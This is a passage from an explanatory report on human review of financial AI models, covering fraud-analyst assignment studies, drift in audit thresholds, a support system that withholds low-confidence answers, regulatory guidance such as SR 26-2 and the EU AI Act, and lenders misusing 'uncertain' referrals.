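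Automatic blocking was harder to justify. With a 5% limit on wrongly blocked payments, the audits never supported it for online or card payments.

### Matching cases to fraud analysts

Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) tested in *FiFAR* whether learning to defer would help a fraud team. They combined a million synthetic bank-account applications with 50 simulated analysts, each with different habits and a limited number of cases per batch. A model declined the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores. Analysts reviewed the next highest until they reached their limits, and the model approved the rest.

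The researchers compared random assignment with two methods that predicted each analyst's mistakes. One gave each case in turn to the best available analyst, and the other optimised assignments across the whole batch. The table shows the loss when analysts reviewed up to 20% of cases in batches of 250. A missed fraud adds 1 to the loss, and a wrongly declined applicant adds about 1/19. The model alone had a loss of 918.

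| Analysts in the team | Random assignment | Best available analyst | Optimised batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 755 | 781 | 789 |
| Standard | 742 | 782 | 788 |
| Strongly swayed by the model's score | 813 | 873 | 810 |
| Reliant on few features | 766 | 770 | 755 |
| Biased against older applicants | 736 | 721 | 714 |

Review by the mixed team cut the loss by 18%, and random assignment worked best. Alves and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few frauds to predict each analyst's mistakes well. Optimising the batch helped with analysts whose errors followed a simpler pattern. Raising the limit on reviews from 20% to 50% of cases did not improve the mixed team's result (759 instead of 755). Analysts who relied heavily on the model's score reduced the loss only about 60% as much as the standard team did, which is another reason to hide the score until they have decided.

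The group's 2024 follow-up, DeCCaF, used a new method to learn from limited records of analysts' decisions. With teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% compared with simpler methods. Better assignment can therefore reduce this cost, but neither project tested it with real analysts.

### From the pandemic to stale audits

In a 2020 Bank of England survey, about a third of banks said the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models. Unemployment rose suddenly, while relief programmes let many borrowers pause their payments. American lenders generally had to keep reporting these borrowers as up to date if they had been up to date before the pause, so a clean recent record no longer meant what it had in the training data. The survey recorded the banks' own assessments and did not measure changes in error rates above a threshold.

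In Deng's bitcoin test, thresholds fixed on earlier data kept fraud among approved transactions at 1.99% on average, just inside the 2% limit. But the error rate exceeded its limit in about a fifth of the checks on individual periods and actions. Thresholds based on recent audits did little better. One likely cause is a sudden change in the data. In 2019, Mark Weber and colleagues reported that models trained on these transactions failed after a dark market shut down.

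Deng's method can make some allowance for such changes by adding a penalty for old labels:

adjusted bound = upper bound from the audits + L × average age of the labels,

where L is the fastest rise in the error rate that the organisation considers plausible. In the one-day example above, the bound was 1.906% and the labels were 15.2 days old on average. The threshold stays within the 2% limit only if L is at most 0.094/15.2, or about 0.006 percentage points a day. When Deng assumed a possible rise of 0.05 points a day, the share of online payments handled automatically fell from 84% to 5%.

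The audits can't determine L, because they describe the past, and a poor choice can lead a team to approve an unsafe threshold. In a stress test with real drift, a team that assumed no drift would have done so almost every time in the worst case. Assuming half the true drift still led to unsafe approval up to 61% of the time, while assuming the full drift kept it to about 4%. An organisation that can't defend a value for L should shorten the delay before labels arrive, since fresher labels need a smaller allowance for drift.

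### A support system that withholds answers

In customer service, a wrong answer about a fee or a deadline can do more harm than no answer. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) describes a confidence score for a financial-industry support system that looks up documents and writes answers from them. The system withholds an answer when its score is low.

The score comes from a probe that reads the language model's internal activity as it writes, because converting that activity into word probabilities discards information. This method outperformed the alternatives tested. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, using activity from only the 16th layer preserved accuracy and shortened the wait, which matters in a live chat.

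A firm that adopts such a score should check that it does more than recognise difficult topics. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, described earlier, a classifier given only the question's wording often did as well as the probes. A score based on topic can still be useful, but it won't catch a wrong answer to an easy question.

The firm also has to weigh the errors avoided against the answers withheld. Suppose the system gets 1,500 of 10,000 questions wrong. If it withholds 2,000 answers, including 1,000 of the wrong ones, the error rate among the rest falls from 15% to about 6%. But it also withholds 1,000 correct answers. Staff would need 200 hours to handle all 2,000 questions at six minutes each. If the firm has nobody to take these questions, customers have to look elsewhere.

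### What supervisors expect

A 2011 letter known as SR 11-7 was the main American guidance on banks' models until April 17, 2026, when the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists other documents the regulators withdrew, including a 1997 guide to credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on money-laundering models.

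The new guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it. It mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks set their own performance thresholds, compare the model's outputs with real outcomes, and consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a model that persistently misses those thresholds. The same principles apply to vendor models. The guidance excludes generative AI and simple rule-based software, so a fixed rule that refers every applicant below a certain credit score may fall outside it even when the scorecard is covered.

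SR 26-2 also does not specifically address *overrides*, in which a person decides against the model's output. MathWorks' *Responding to SR 26-2* (2026) notes that SR 11-7 called for analysing them and warns banks not to treat the omission as permission to stop. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. Analysing overrides is also useful to banks because loans approved against the scorecard provide some of the few outcomes for applicants below the cutoff, although underwriters chose those applicants for a reason and they may not be typical of the group.

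Some other countries have explicit rules on overriding models. The Central Bank of Bahrain requires banks to identify overrides of model-based ratings and track their performance separately. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates requires banks to document and justify each override, examine whether a weakness in the model caused it, and report overrides to senior management and the board.

In November, the OCC (2026), which supervises American national banks, published a framework for its examiners on generative AI and agents. It covers credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service, and suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework distinguishes between a person who approves each action in advance and one who monitors the system and can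 step in. It also suggests matching monitoring thresholds to the possible harm and watching for rare, serious failures as well as average performance. Like SR 26-2, it creates no binding requirements. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have a similar set of questions and risk tiers for their examiners.

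The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must state how accurate the systems are and design them for human oversight, and lenders must monitor them in use. The Act sets no numerical threshold. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so lenders should check which date applies.

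EU data-protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many important decisions made solely by a machine. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Referring an application to an underwriter who always follows the score may therefore not count as human review.

### When "uncertain" hides a refusal

A lender can also misuse referral. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that labels unwanted applicants "uncertain" and sends them through a slow, demanding review until they give up. The lender's records show few outright refusals, so regulators have less reason to investigate. An honest lender can cause similar harm by accident because, as noted earlier, uncertainty tends to concentrate in under-represented groups.

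Approval rates at the scorecard stage would not reveal either problem. A lender or regulator should compare groups on how many applicants the model refers, how long they wait, how many withdraw and how many finally get a loan. They should also check whether the model's confidence understates its accuracy for the referred group. Selective labels limit this check, since the lender never learns whether applicants who withdrew would have repaid.
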